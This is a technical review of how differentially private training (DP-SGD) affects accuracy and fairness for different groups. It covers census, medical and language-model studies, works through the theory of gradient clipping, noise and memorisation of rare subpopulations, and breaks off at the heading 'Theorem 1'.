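In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) trained models with DP-SGD to predict income from census records of US adults (the Adult dataset) and from a Dutch census. In both datasets, the group that lost more accuracy was either the majority or the same size as the other group.

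| Data | Group | People | Accuracy, non-private | Accuracy, private | Privacy cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ε = 3.1 | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | 7 |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | 3 |
| Dutch, ε = 2.66 | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | 15 |
| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 5 |

Men make up two thirds of the Adult data but lost more than twice as much accuracy as women. In the Dutch data, where the groups are the same size, men lost three times as much as women. DP-SGD reversed the accuracy gap in the Dutch data, from 3 points in favor of men to 8 points in favor of women.

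According to Demelius and colleagues, 31% of the men and 12% of the women in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000. A model that answered "no" for everyone would therefore be right for 69% of men and 88% of women, almost exactly matching the private model's accuracy. The private model may have learned hardly anything, in which case men lost more accuracy mainly because more of them have high incomes. However, Xu and colleagues found that in the digits dataset and both census datasets, the group that lost more accuracy had larger gradients during private training.

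Noe, Herskind and Søgaard (2022), in *Exploring the Unfairness of DP-SGD Across Settings*, tested three methods for detecting toxic comments about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people. With private logistic regression, a simple linear model, accuracy was lower and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was wider under stricter privacy. The same was true of Group-DRO, a method designed to protect the worst-served group.

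The third method used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress each comment's data into fewer numbers before classification. Here privacy had no significant effect on fairness, and accuracy varied by at most half a point. The researchers warn that this is probably not good news, because the classifier seemed able to recover private information from the compressed data. The theory suggests this is possible because a classifier that trains in the ordinary way on everyone's compressed comments uses the raw data again, and the privacy guarantee for the compression rule does not cover that second use. The small losses in accuracy and fairness may therefore reflect weak privacy protection.

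### What depends on tuning

When Xu and colleagues repeated the digit test with 500 eights, their private model classified only 25% of eights correctly, down from 93% without privacy. That loss of 68 points is much larger than the 20 points Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found. The privacy levels were almost the same, with ε at 6.55 in the repeat and 6.23 in the earlier test. The earlier value is probably lower because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov calculated ε as if the dataset still had 60,000 images. Xu and colleagues' private model was also much less accurate overall, at 88% against 97.5% for the earlier private model, so differences in training probably explain most of the extra loss.

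Most early studies chose the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate, batch size and clipping bound) that worked best without privacy and reused them for private training. De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that this reuse was the main problem, and that a private model with its own well-chosen settings need not be less fair.

Demelius and colleagues tested that argument on their six datasets. They tried up to 384 combinations of settings for the private models and up to 128 for the ordinary ones, then picked the most accurate. Before this tuning, private training had significantly widened the accuracy gap on Adult, Compas, the celebrity photographs and the digits. It had not done so on a dataset of bar exam results or on ACSEmployment, even though people with difficulty seeing make up only 2% of ACSEmployment.

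Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets. It narrowed the accuracy gap on Adult, Compas and the bar exam data, but Compas was the only one where it removed the harm that private training had added. The gap did not narrow significantly on the celebrity photographs or the digits.

They also reanalysed the numbers published by de Oliveira and colleagues. Tuning had indeed removed the harm on a US income dataset. On Adult, where groups were defined by race and sex together, tuning did not narrow the gap between groups in how well the model ranked people. So tuning helps, but it does not reliably solve the problem.

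On Adult, Compas and the celebrity photographs, Demelius and colleagues found that settings that made a private model more accurate also tended to narrow the accuracy gap between groups. The most accurate private models had similar gaps to one another, so choosing settings for fairness directly would probably have gained little. Reusing the settings of a non-private model gave unpredictable results, sometimes good and sometimes much worse.

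Each of these comparisons rests on five training runs, and the researchers did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so a few of the significant differences may be due to chance. The search for good settings also uses the private data, but the stated ε = 5 does not account for it. Guaranteeing ε = 5 for the whole process would require adding noise to the search or using less of the privacy budget for the final model, although tests of actual attacks suggest that the real leak is small.

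The larger accuracy loss on the rare digit is the most reliable finding, since three teams have reproduced it and tuning did not eliminate it. Results for sex and other personal characteristics are much less consistent.

### Medical models

Early results from private training in medicine were discouraging. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) trained models on 21,877 intensive care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. It measured performance by area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC of a logistic regression predicting death in intensive care fell from 0.82 without privacy to 0.60 at ε = 3.54. The AUC of a large network on the X-rays fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at ε = 0.84.

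Standard fairness measures comparing Black with white patients and men with women hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the collapse in accuracy, since a model whose predictions are little better than guesses performs equally badly for every group. They therefore also estimated how much each group's training records helped the logistic regression predict death. The records that helped most in predicting outcomes for Black patients came from other Black patients without privacy, but from white patients with it. This is a plausible sign of harm, but it rests on averages of values that vary enormously between patients, and the method works only for simple models.

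Suriyakumar and colleagues also trained with very little noise, at ε of about 174,000. A guarantee that weak permits almost any model, yet the X-ray network's AUC was still only 0.51. The training procedure, rather than the privacy guarantee, must account for most of that loss in AUC.

Three years later, Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that better training could reduce the loss in accuracy. They took a network pretrained on millions of public images and used DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on X-rays. They also used very large batches, tuned the noise and averaged the parameters during training. On CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 chest X-rays, the AUC was 89.2% at ε = 8 and 86.3% at ε = 1, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained without privacy.

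They then compared groups defined by age, sex and race on a second collection of 377,000 X-rays. For each group, they measured how far AUC fell below the AUC for all patients, averaged over 20 training runs. These shortfalls were about the same for private and ordinary models. The difference between the two varied more for small groups but centred on zero at every group size. They report the same for CheXpert, for smaller values of ε and for models without pre-training on public data.

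This is good evidence that private training need not widen gaps between patient groups, but it has limits. The guarantee covers only the X-rays, not the images used earlier. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients within a group, so it would not change if all of one group's scores shifted down and the model began to miss more sick patients in that group. Berrada and colleagues also note that very small groups may still fare worse.

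*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found that medical studies almost never used techniques designed to make models fairer. The journal version, which covers 74 studies, found that accuracy often falls sharply at ε near 1 but can stay clinically acceptable near 10 with good pretraining. Accuracy held up best on chest X-rays and CT scans. It held up less well on tissue slides, skin images and recordings of disordered speech, largely because those datasets are smaller or more varied. The encouraging X-ray results may therefore not carry over to other kinds of medical data.

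### Language models

Researchers often test whether language models favour stereotypes, rather than whether they are equally accurate for every group. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares VaultGemma-1B with two models trained without differential privacy, one of the same size from a newer family and one twice as large from VaultGemma's own family. Google trained VaultGemma-1B with DP-SGD from the start at ε = 2, and in May 2026 it was the only publicly available large language model trained this way.

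In one set of tests, the researchers gave each model pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and recorded which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. A score of 50 means no preference, and a higher score means a preference for the stereotyped sentences.

| Test | VaultGemma-1B, private | Gemma-3, same size | Gemma-2, twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, missing word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
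| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, stereotypes matter | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma, the private model, favoured stereotypes least in four of the five tests. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise stop the model from memorising common associations between groups and traits. But both comparison models also differ from VaultGemma in ways other than privacy. VaultGemma was also slightly less likely to prefer a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one, so its lower stereotype scores may partly reflect weaker language ability.

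The advantage did not reliably extend to the text the models generated. When the models continued texts about men, women, Black people or white people, the private model had the smallest gap in how respectfully it described the groups in three of four comparisons, but it never had the smallest gap in positive or negative tone. Two other tests, predicting outcomes from personal records and answering multiple-choice questions, were mostly uninformative because the models did little better than guessing.

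DP-SGD may have a different effect when developers use it only for fine-tuning. Many developers start from an ordinary language model and use DP-SGD to train it further on their own sensitive data. Tenorio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues, which found that private fine-tuning can make stereotyped output more common because examples that contradict the stereotypes have less influence.

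## Why gradient clipping and noise cost some groups more

In the digit experiment, clipping alone and noise alone each lowered the network's accuracy on the rare eights by 4 points, but together they lowered it by 20. The small number of eights in each batch explains much of this. Only 500 of the 54,649 training images were eights, so an average batch of 256 contained 2.3 eights and about 28 of each common digit. Clipping limited each example's gradient to a norm of 1, so in an average batch the eights' gradients could add up to a norm of at most 2.3, compared with about 28 for a common digit.

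A class's pull is obscured mainly by the noise in its own direction, which had a standard deviation of 0.8. In a single step, the eights' largest possible pull was 2.9 times this standard deviation, and a common digit's was 35 times. Over many steps, a steady pull grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of that number. The eights would therefore need about 144 steps to stand out from the noise as clearly as a common digit does in one.

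Clipping or noise alone does much less damage than the two together. Without clipping, the eights' gradients had lengths of over 20, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest was enough to outweigh the noise. Without noise, the eights' pull of 2.3 is weak, but little opposes it.

Clipping also weakens a correction that ordinary training makes. When the model gets a class wrong, that class produces long gradients, which change the model more until it learns the class. In ordinary training, the average gradient of the eights began at length 12, against less than 3 for the common digits, and after ten epochs all of these averages were below 1. Under DP-SGD, the eights' average gradient grew to 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs, while those of the common digits fell from 23 to 11. Clipping limited each eight's contribution to a length of at most 1, even though the model was making large errors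 on the eights.

Changing the batch size does not raise this cap on a small group's influence. With smaller batches, each example appears less often, so the same privacy budget allows a higher clipping bound. According to *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026), the best bound in very long training is inversely proportional to the share of the data in each batch. If batches are a tenth of the size and the bound is ten times higher, a group's largest possible influence stays the same, because it depends only on how many members the group has.

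### Splitting the harm into clipping and noise

The arithmetic above limits a group's influence but doesn't give the size of its loss. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (Tran, Dinh and Fioretto, 2021) derives an approximate formula for that loss. It compares one DP-SGD step with one ordinary step from the same parameters, and splits the difference in a group's loss into a part due to clipping and a part due to noise.

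The derivation approximates the loss of group a near the current parameters θ by a curved surface. If the algorithm moves the parameters by −ηu, where η is the learning rate and u is the update, then

L_a(θ − ηu) ≈ L_a(θ) − η⟨g_a, u⟩ + (η²/2) · uᵀH_a u

Here L_a is the group's average loss and g_a is its average gradient. The inner product ⟨g_a, u⟩ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is large when the update points in a direction that reduces the group's loss. H_a is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the group's loss, and uᵀH_a u measures how sharply the loss curves along u.

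In ordinary training, u is the batch's average gradient g_B. In DP-SGD, u is the average clipped gradient ḡ_B plus random noise, which has standard deviation zC/b in each parameter (z is the noise multiplier, C the clipping bound and b the batch size). Inserting both updates into the formula, averaging over batches and noise, and subtracting gives the group's extra loss:

- from clipping: η⟨g_a, g − ḡ⟩ + (η²/2) · (E[ḡ_BᵀH_a ḡ_B] − E[g_BᵀH_a g_B])
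- from noise: (η²/2) · (zC/b)² · Tr(H_a)

The vectors g and ḡ are the average gradients over the whole dataset before and after clipping, and E is the average over batches. The trace, Tr(H_a), is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which gives the total curvature over all parameters. The noise averages to zero, so it affects only the quadratic part of the formula, where its square has a nonzero average. Tran and colleagues leave the division by b out of their noise term, although their algorithm performs it. This omission changes the size of the harm from noise but not which group is harmed more.

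The noise term has the same form as the bias in school funding, except that it depends on the curvature of a group's loss instead of the curvature of the allocation formula.

Raising the clipping bound C makes DP-SGD cut less from the gradients, but the noise term grows with C². When C is low, clipping causes more harm than noise. The two terms depend on different properties of a group, so changing C could change which group loses more. This may be one reason results for men and women varied so much between studies.

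### Uncertain predictions and unusual people

A simple model shows which groups have high curvature. Take a linear classifier that converts its scores into probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each class. For a single person with input x, a list of numbers such as age and income, the Hessian that Tran and colleagues use has the trace

Tr(H) = (1 − Σfₖ²) · ‖x‖²

The term in brackets is larger when the model is less certain. If a two-class model gives each class a probability of 0.5, the term is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If it gives one class 0.95, the term is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095. The uncertain prediction is therefore about five times as exposed to noise as the confident one. A person for whom both classes are equally probable is at the decision boundary, where a small change in the parameters can reverse the decision.

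The gradient of the same classifier has length ‖y − f‖ · ‖x‖, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The table compares the two quantities for an input of length 1.

| Probability the model gives the correct class | Gradient length (exposure to clipping) | Curvature (exposure to noise) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.34 | 0.095 |

Noise does the most harm to people whose predictions are near the decision boundary. Clipping most reduces the influence of people the model misclassifies with high confidence, whose data could also improve the model most.

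Long inputs increase exposure to both clipping and noise. Doubling an input's length doubles the length of its gradient and quadruples its curvature. Tran and colleagues standardised every feature in their data to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so long inputs belonged to people whose values were far from average. They also derive similar relationships for a neural network with one hidden layer.

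The bracketed term helps explain why men lost more accuracy than women on the Adult income data. If a model based its predictions only on the share of high earners in each sex (31% of men and 12% of women), the term would be 0.43 for men and 0.21 for women. Men would be about twice as exposed to noise because their incomes were harder to predict.

To study noise without clipping, Tran and colleagues also analysed output perturbation, which trains a model normally and then adds noise once to the finished parameters. On two datasets, with 100 runs at each setting, the groups with the larger trace tended to have the larger excessive risk gap. As expected, the relationship weakened as ε rose from 0.005 to 0.5, because a higher ε means less noise. The gaps narrowed when they standardised each group's inputs separately, which supports the idea that input length matters. Groups with longer inputs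 also tended to lose more in DP-SGD. However, each dataset had only two groups, so the pattern is consistent but rests on a few pairs, and other differences between the groups may have contributed.

### What clipping removes

The main part of the clipping harm is η⟨g_a, g − ḡ⟩, where g − ḡ is the part of the average gradient that clipping removes. Tran and colleagues tracked the remaining part of the harm, which involves the Hessian, while training a small neural network and found it negligible. A group therefore loses most when the removed part of the gradient points in the same direction as the group's own gradient, g_a.

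In an invented example, a model with two parameters is trained on a batch of ten people. Nine belong to a majority, and each has the gradient (1, 0). The tenth belongs to a minority and has the gradient (0, 10), because the model does badly on that group. Clipping to a bound of 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged and shortens the minority's to (0, 1), so the batch average changes from (0.9, 1.0) to (0.9, 0.1).

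Clipping removes (0, 0.9), which lies entirely in the minority's direction. To first order, the minority's loss falls by 10η with the ordinary step but by only η with the clipped step. The majority's loss falls by 0.9η in both cases.

Tran and colleagues also looked for a simple test of when clipping must harm one group more than another. Suppose groups a and b make up shares p_a and p_b of the data. They proved that clipping costs group a more whenever

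‖g_a‖ · (p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ (5/2)C + ‖g_b‖ · (1 + p_b + p_b²/2)

The proof assumes a smooth, convex loss (one where every local minimum is a global minimum), a small learning rate and batches whose average gradients hardly vary in length. Even when these assumptions hold, the condition is very hard for a small group to meet. The table gives the minimum ratio of group a's gradient length to group b's. It ignores the clipping bound, which raises the minimum further.

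| Group a's share of the data | Group a's gradient must be longer by a factor of at least |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 1% | 249 |

In the invented batch, the minority makes up 10% of the data and its gradient is ten times as long as the majority's. With the clipping bound included, the condition requires the minority's gradient to be 51 times as long, so it is not met, even though the minority has lost nine tenths of its progress. In the digit experiment, eights were 0.9% of the images. To meet the condition, their gradients would have had to be about 270 times as long as those of the other digits, but they were about ten times as long at the end of private training.

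The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so clipping may still harm a group more even if the group fails it. The condition is strict because the proof assumes the worst possible angle between every pair of gradients. In practice, it can guarantee that clipping harms a large group more, but it can almost never guarantee this for a small group.

Tran and colleagues also found that group size may not be the main cause of unequal harm. When they discarded records to change the relative sizes of the two groups in three datasets, neither the gradient lengths nor the excessive risk changed noticeably. This agrees with the smile-detection study, in which cutting the share of men from 30% to 1% hardly changed the accuracy gap.

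The result seems to conflict with the arithmetic for the eights, probably because the two cases differ in what the model has to learn. The model can learn what an eight looks like only from examples of eights. One of the three datasets records which customers accepted a bank's offer, with groups defined by age. Older and younger customers probably accept for similar reasons, so the model also learns about the older customers from the younger customers' records.

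### Clipping can turn the gradient

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that clipping does the most harm by changing the direction of the update. Clipping shortens some gradients in a batch more than others, so the average also turns away from the people with the longest gradients. In the invented batch, it turns by about 42 degrees.

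We can separate clipping's effect on the length of the average gradient from its effect on the direction by adding an intermediate step that has the length of the clipped average and the direction of the unclipped one.

| Update | Fall in majority's loss | Fall in minority's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped: (0.9, 1.0) | 0.90η | 10.0η |
| Shortened only: (0.61, 0.67) | 0.61η | 6.7η |
| Clipped: (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90η | 1.0η |

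Shortening the update slows both groups by a third, which a higher learning rate would offset. Turning the update then restores all of the majority's lost progress and removes most of the minority's remaining progress, and no change in the learning rate can correct that. The error also accumulates, because clipping turns the update away from the same group step after step.

Esipova and colleagues split the clipping harm in the formula by Tran and colleagues in the same way. The main part of the direction harm to group a is

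η · ‖g_a‖ · E[‖ḡ_B‖ · (cos θ_a − cos θ̄_a)]

where θ_a is the angle between the group's gradient and the batch's average gradient before clipping, and θ̄_a is the angle after clipping. If clipping leaves the angles unchanged, this harm is zero however long the group's gradients are. If clipping does change them, the harm grows with gradient length.

From this they derived their own sufficient condition for one group to suffer more than another. It holds easily in the invented batch, where the side that must be larger is 0.57 and the other is 0.05. They also compared their bound with the lower bound from Tran and colleagues' proof on the Adult data, where clipping harmed one sex more than the other. Tran and colleagues' bound was negative at every step, so it did not detect the harm. The new bound closely followed the measured difference in direction harm, even though its proof requires a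 convex loss and the network's loss was not convex.

They also tested the two errors separately on handwritten digits, again with about 500 eights and with no noise. With only the shortening, the network classified 99.0% of twos and 93.5% of eights correctly. With only the turning, it classified 96.8% of twos and 84.1% of eights correctly, and its loss on the eights was about 100 times as high.

However, the test lacks a clear baseline. In the same paper's main experiments, a network trained without clipping got only 84.3% of eights right. The two sets of experiments must have used different training settings, so we cannot tell how much changing the gradient's direction lowered accuracy compared with ordinary training.

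Further evidence comes from a version of DP-SGD that shrinks nearly all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, which preserves their average direction. It almost eliminated the harm from changing the average gradient's direction but increased the harm from shortening it. It also reduced the difference in accuracy loss between eights and twos from 49 points to 13. On Adult, with equal numbers of men and women, standard DP-SGD reduced accuracy by 10.6 points for men and 3.6 for women, while the modified version caused no measurable loss for either group.

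However, the standard DP-SGD models in this comparison were unusually weak. They classified 89% of twos and 26% of eights correctly, compared with 98% and 77% in the original digit experiment. That experiment used the same clipping bound, noise multiplier and batch size, but a different network and a learning rate five times as high. Even the modified version did not reach the original figures. On Adult, the standard private model again did hardly better than predicting "no" for everyone. Better settings might have closed some of these gaps without any change to the clipping.

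The original digit experiment also suggests that changing the gradient's direction is not enough to cause the large loss on eights. Clipping without noise changes the direction too, but it reduced accuracy on the eights by only 4 points. Noise may prolong the problem. Without noise, the eights' average gradient fell from 116 to below 20 as the network learned them, so clipping distorted the average less and less. With noise, the eights' gradient stayed above 100, and the distortion continued to the end of training.

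Esipova and colleagues point out two limits to their analysis. First, how much of the harm comes from changing the update's direction and how much from changing its length depends on which change is made first. In the invented batch, turning accounts for 8.5η of the minority's 9η loss if we turn the update before shortening it, but 5.7η if we shorten it first. Second, the formulas describe a single step. Over thousands of steps the private and ordinary models move apart, so adding up the harms from each step does not give a group's excessive risk at the end of training.

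### A theory for a small neural network

The formula by Tran and colleagues applies only if the loss is smooth, and the conditions for comparing groups also require it to be convex. Many neural networks meet neither requirement because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, avoid both requirements by analysing one small network on one kind of artificial data.

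Each example in the data has two patches, like the two halves of an image. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other contains only random noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one, just as a handwritten seven may or may not have a crossbar. The features are at right angles to one another, so learning one does not help the network learn another. The network has one layer of ReLU units, half for each class, and every unit is applied to both patches.

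The proof also needs several conditions:

- The batch is a fixed share of the dataset.
- The learning rate is small.
- Every feature is long compared with both the random noise in the patches and the noise that DP-SGD adds.
- The loss on any example never falls below some positive constant.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the network's loss on new examples from a group is at most

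L₀ · exp(−κΛγ‖u‖²T/m) + O(1/(√n · γΛ)) + O(m/(ΛγF))

Here L₀ is the loss before training, T the number of steps, n the number of training examples, m the number of units for each class and κ an unspecified constant. O(·) means "up to a constant factor". The first term shrinks as training continues, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is the error due to privacy. Three quantities vary from group to group, and Xu and Chen identify each as a source of unequal harm:

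- Data imbalance: γ is the group's share of the data. If the share is half as large, the privacy error is twice as large.
- Feature disparity: u is the group's feature, and F is its length divided by the standard deviation of the DP-SGD noise. Xu and Chen call F the feature-to-noise ratio. The weaker a group's feature, the more easily noise hides it.
- Gradient clipping: Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σ√d), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a patch and d the number of values in the patch. Λ is smaller for groups whose examples produce longer gradients.

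The last two effects partly offset each other, because a longer feature stands out better from the noise but also loses more to clipping. Xu and Chen tested the theory on artificial data with the four groups below. The last column is calculated from the theorem's privacy term, relative to the first group, not measured.

| Group | Feature length | Share of data | Relative privacy error |
|---|---|---|---|
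| Class 1, common feature | 4 | 44% | 1 |
| Class 1, rare feature | 2 | 22% | 2.7 |
| Class 2, common feature | 1.5 | 22% | 3.1 |
| Class 2, rare feature | 0.5 | 11% | 13 |

As the theorem predicts, loss in the experiment generally rose with DP-SGD noise, groups with longer features had lower loss, and the gaps widened as the noise increased. But the groups with short features were also mostly the small ones, so the experiment cannot show how much each property contributed.

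The bound also shows why longer training doesn't solve the problem. A group with a small share or a weak feature needs more steps before the first term becomes small. But for a fixed ε, more steps require more noise per step, and the privacy error grows with the square root of T. By the time the network has learned a rare feature, the added noise may have cancelled the benefit.

Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the average loss. This bound grows with the square of the DP-SGD noise and is larger for groups with small shares and weak features. With enough training examples, it implies that some of the privacy error is unavoidable for this network. The two bounds do not prove that one group's loss is higher than another's, because the constants in them are unspecified.

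Accuracy can fall less steadily than loss rises. In simulations, Xu and Chen found a sharp boundary between combinations of feature length and noise where privacy reduced accuracy only a little and those where it reduced accuracy a lot.

Their test on handwritten digits also shows a sudden drop. They trained with DP-SGD at ε = 3 on 3,000 images of each digit except five, and varied the number of fives. Accuracy on the fives was 97% with 3,000 images, 96% with 1,000 and 93% with 500, but 71% with 100. They report no comparison without privacy, so some of the drop may come from having fewer images.

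The theory also covers networks that developers first train on public data and then fine-tune privately. The bound on the loss rises as the features in the private data differ more from the public ones, and a large enough difference can make pretraining worse than training from scratch. Xu and Chen rotated the private images in a test on photographs of objects, and the accuracy of a privately fine-tuned network fell from 91% with no rotation to 37% at 67.5 degrees. They did not compare groups in this test, but if the public images resemble one group more than another, we expect pretraining to help that group more. This is a reason for caution about the encouraging results on chest X-rays.

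The theory's implications for group size depend most on the assumption that features never overlap. Under that assumption, the network learns nothing about rare examples from common ones, so a small group must supply all the evidence for its own feature. The rare eights were nearly in that position. Bank customers of different ages probably share most of the patterns the model needs, and for groups like these, the finding by Tran and colleagues that size matters little is the better guide.

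## Why a private learner fails on rare subpopulations

DP-SGD hides the contribution of rare examples under noise. A better training algorithm might avoid some of the resulting harm, but not all of it. If a model can learn about a few people only from their own records, every differentially private algorithm must make mistakes about them, however much computing power it uses. Such a set of similar examples is called a subpopulation. Subpopulations are often much smaller than legally protected groups, and one protected group can contain thousands of them.

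### A minimum error for every private algorithm

Suppose a hospital's records include s patients with a rare combination of symptoms. A drug helps either all such patients or none of them. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and the other records contain no information about which is true.

The two possible datasets, D_yes and D_no, differ only in the outcomes of these s patients. Let r_yes be the probability that a model trained on D_yes gives the wrong answer for such patients, and r_no the same probability for D_no.

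A model trained on D_yes answers "yes" with probability 1 − r_yes. By group privacy, a model trained on D_no must answer "yes" with at least e^(−sε) times that probability, and there "yes" is wrong. The argument also works in the other direction, so

r_no ≥ e^(−sε) · (1 − r_yes)

r_yes ≥ e^(−sε) · (1 − r_no)

Adding the two lines and writing r for the average of the two errors gives r ≥ e^(−sε) · (1 − r), which rearranges to

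r ≥ 1 / (1 + e^(sε))

This is the minimum average error under pure differential privacy. Guessing would give 50%.

| Examples of the subpopulation (s) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 27% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 38% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 20 | 12% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 50 | 0.7% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Only the product sε matters, so 50 examples at ε = 0.1 give the same minimum as five at ε = 1.

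The minimum error rate rises with the number of possible labels. For K equally likely labels, it is (K − 1)/(K − 1 + e^(sε)), where s is the number of training examples from the subpopulation. With ten labels and ε = 1, a private model must be wrong at least 77% of the time on a subpopulation with one training example and at least 6% of the time on one with five.

With more than one example, even the best private algorithm does worse than the table suggests. Suppose s is even, and consider a third dataset in which the drug helped half of the s patients. This dataset is s/2 records away from both D_yes and D_no. By group privacy, if a model trained on it gives an answer with probability p, models trained on D_yes and D_no must each give that answer with probability at least pe^(−sε/2). The average error over D_yes and D_no is therefore at least ½e^(−sε/2). For four examples at ε = 1, this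 lower bound is 6.8% instead of 1.8%.

These formulas use the replacement convention. Under the add-or-remove convention, which DP-SGD usually follows, comparing D_yes and D_no with a dataset that lacks the s patients gives a minimum error of ½e^(−sε). With one patient and ε = 1, the error is then at least 18%, instead of 27%.

Approximate differential privacy changes these figures very little when s and ε are small. For five examples at ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the group privacy lemma in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021) implies that δ lowers the minimum by less than 0.1% of its value.

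### Why accuracy on rare cases requires memorisation

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that rare cases together contribute a lot to overall accuracy, so the minimum error matters. Feldman wanted to explain why the most accurate neural networks fit nearly all of their training examples, including strange ones that seem unhelpful for predicting other examples.

In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of many subpopulations. A class of bird photographs, for instance, includes many species seen from many angles. A few subpopulations are common, and a great many rare ones form the "long tail" of the data.

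A training set of n examples therefore contains many subpopulations that appear only once. Some make up about 1/n of the population, so similar cases will turn up again when people use the model. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever recur. A learner can't tell the two kinds apart from one example, so if it ignores all single examples, it also loses the useful ones. It has to memorise both kinds to come close to the best possible accuracy.

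Feldman defines memorisation as a difference between two probabilities:

mem = Pr[correct on example i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on example i, trained without i]

An algorithm has memorised a label if this difference is large, such as 0.5 or more.

Feldman then proved that a learner's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of single examples it gets wrong, where a single example is the only training example from its subpopulation. τ₁ is the average population share of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training data. In one calculation with 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and ten classes, the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then single examples. The best possible algorithm has an error of about 15%, and the error of an algorithm that does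 not fit the single examples is about 7 percentage points higher.

Differential privacy limits memorisation. Under pure differential privacy, adding one example can raise the probability of a correct answer by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 at ε = 1.

Feldman also calculated how the accuracy loss differs between groups. The table assumes ten classes and a learner whose memorisation is limited to 50 percentage points. For subpopulations with a single training example, this limit causes the same loss as differential privacy with ε of about 1.8.

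| Training examples in the group | Subpopulations in the group | Lowest possible error | Added error from limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

A group can therefore lose more accuracy because it is small or because its members vary more, since either leaves it with fewer examples per subpopulation. So two groups of equal size can lose different amounts of accuracy, as men and women did in the Dutch census data, although no one has tested whether variation within the groups explains that result.

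Feldman and Zhang later tested the theory on standard image collections. Removing memorised examples from the training data noticeably reduced accuracy. They also found many unusual test images that the model classified correctly only if one particular similar-looking image was in the training data. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), notes that later work on language also supported the theory, but that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare features also help a model handle new combinations of them.

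### Accurate, private and unequal

*How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) uses a similar model to study fairness. It divides the population into a majority group and a minority group. The majority group consists of a few common subpopulations, each with a fixed share of the data. The minority group combines all the rare subpopulations, whoever they are. There are N of them, and together they make up a share p of the data. N grows in proportion to the number of training examples m, so the rare subpopulations stay rare.

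The accuracy discrepancy measures unfairness as the minority group's error rate minus the overall error rate. If the minority group makes up a fraction p of the population, this equals (1 − p) times the minority group's error rate minus the majority group's, that is, (1 − p)(minority error − majority error).

They illustrate the problem with a simple private algorithm for two labels:

1. Flip the label of each training example with probability η = 1/(1 + e^ε).
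2. For each subpopulation in the data, predict the more common label after the flips.
3. For a subpopulation that is missing from the data, predict a random label.

At ε = 0.1, the algorithm flips each label with probability 47.5%. A majority vote over 10,000 examples of a subpopulation still gives the true label almost every time, but a vote over five examples is wrong 45% of the time.

Sanyal and colleagues apply this to 100,000 training examples. Eight common subpopulations make up 80% of the population, and 100,000 rare ones make up the other 20%. On average, the training data contain 0.2 examples of each rare subpopulation, and 82% of the rare subpopulations are missing. The table gives the resulting error rates if the two labels are equally likely.

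| | No privacy (no flips) | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the majority group | 0% | practically 0% |
| Error on the minority group | 41% | 50% |
| Overall error | 8% | 10% |
| Accuracy discrepancy | 33 points | 40 points |

The private algorithm is 90% accurate overall but no better than guessing on the minority. Most of this failure would occur without privacy, because no algorithm can learn the label of a subpopulation that is missing from the data. Privacy increases the discrepancy from 33 points to 40.

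#### Theorem 1

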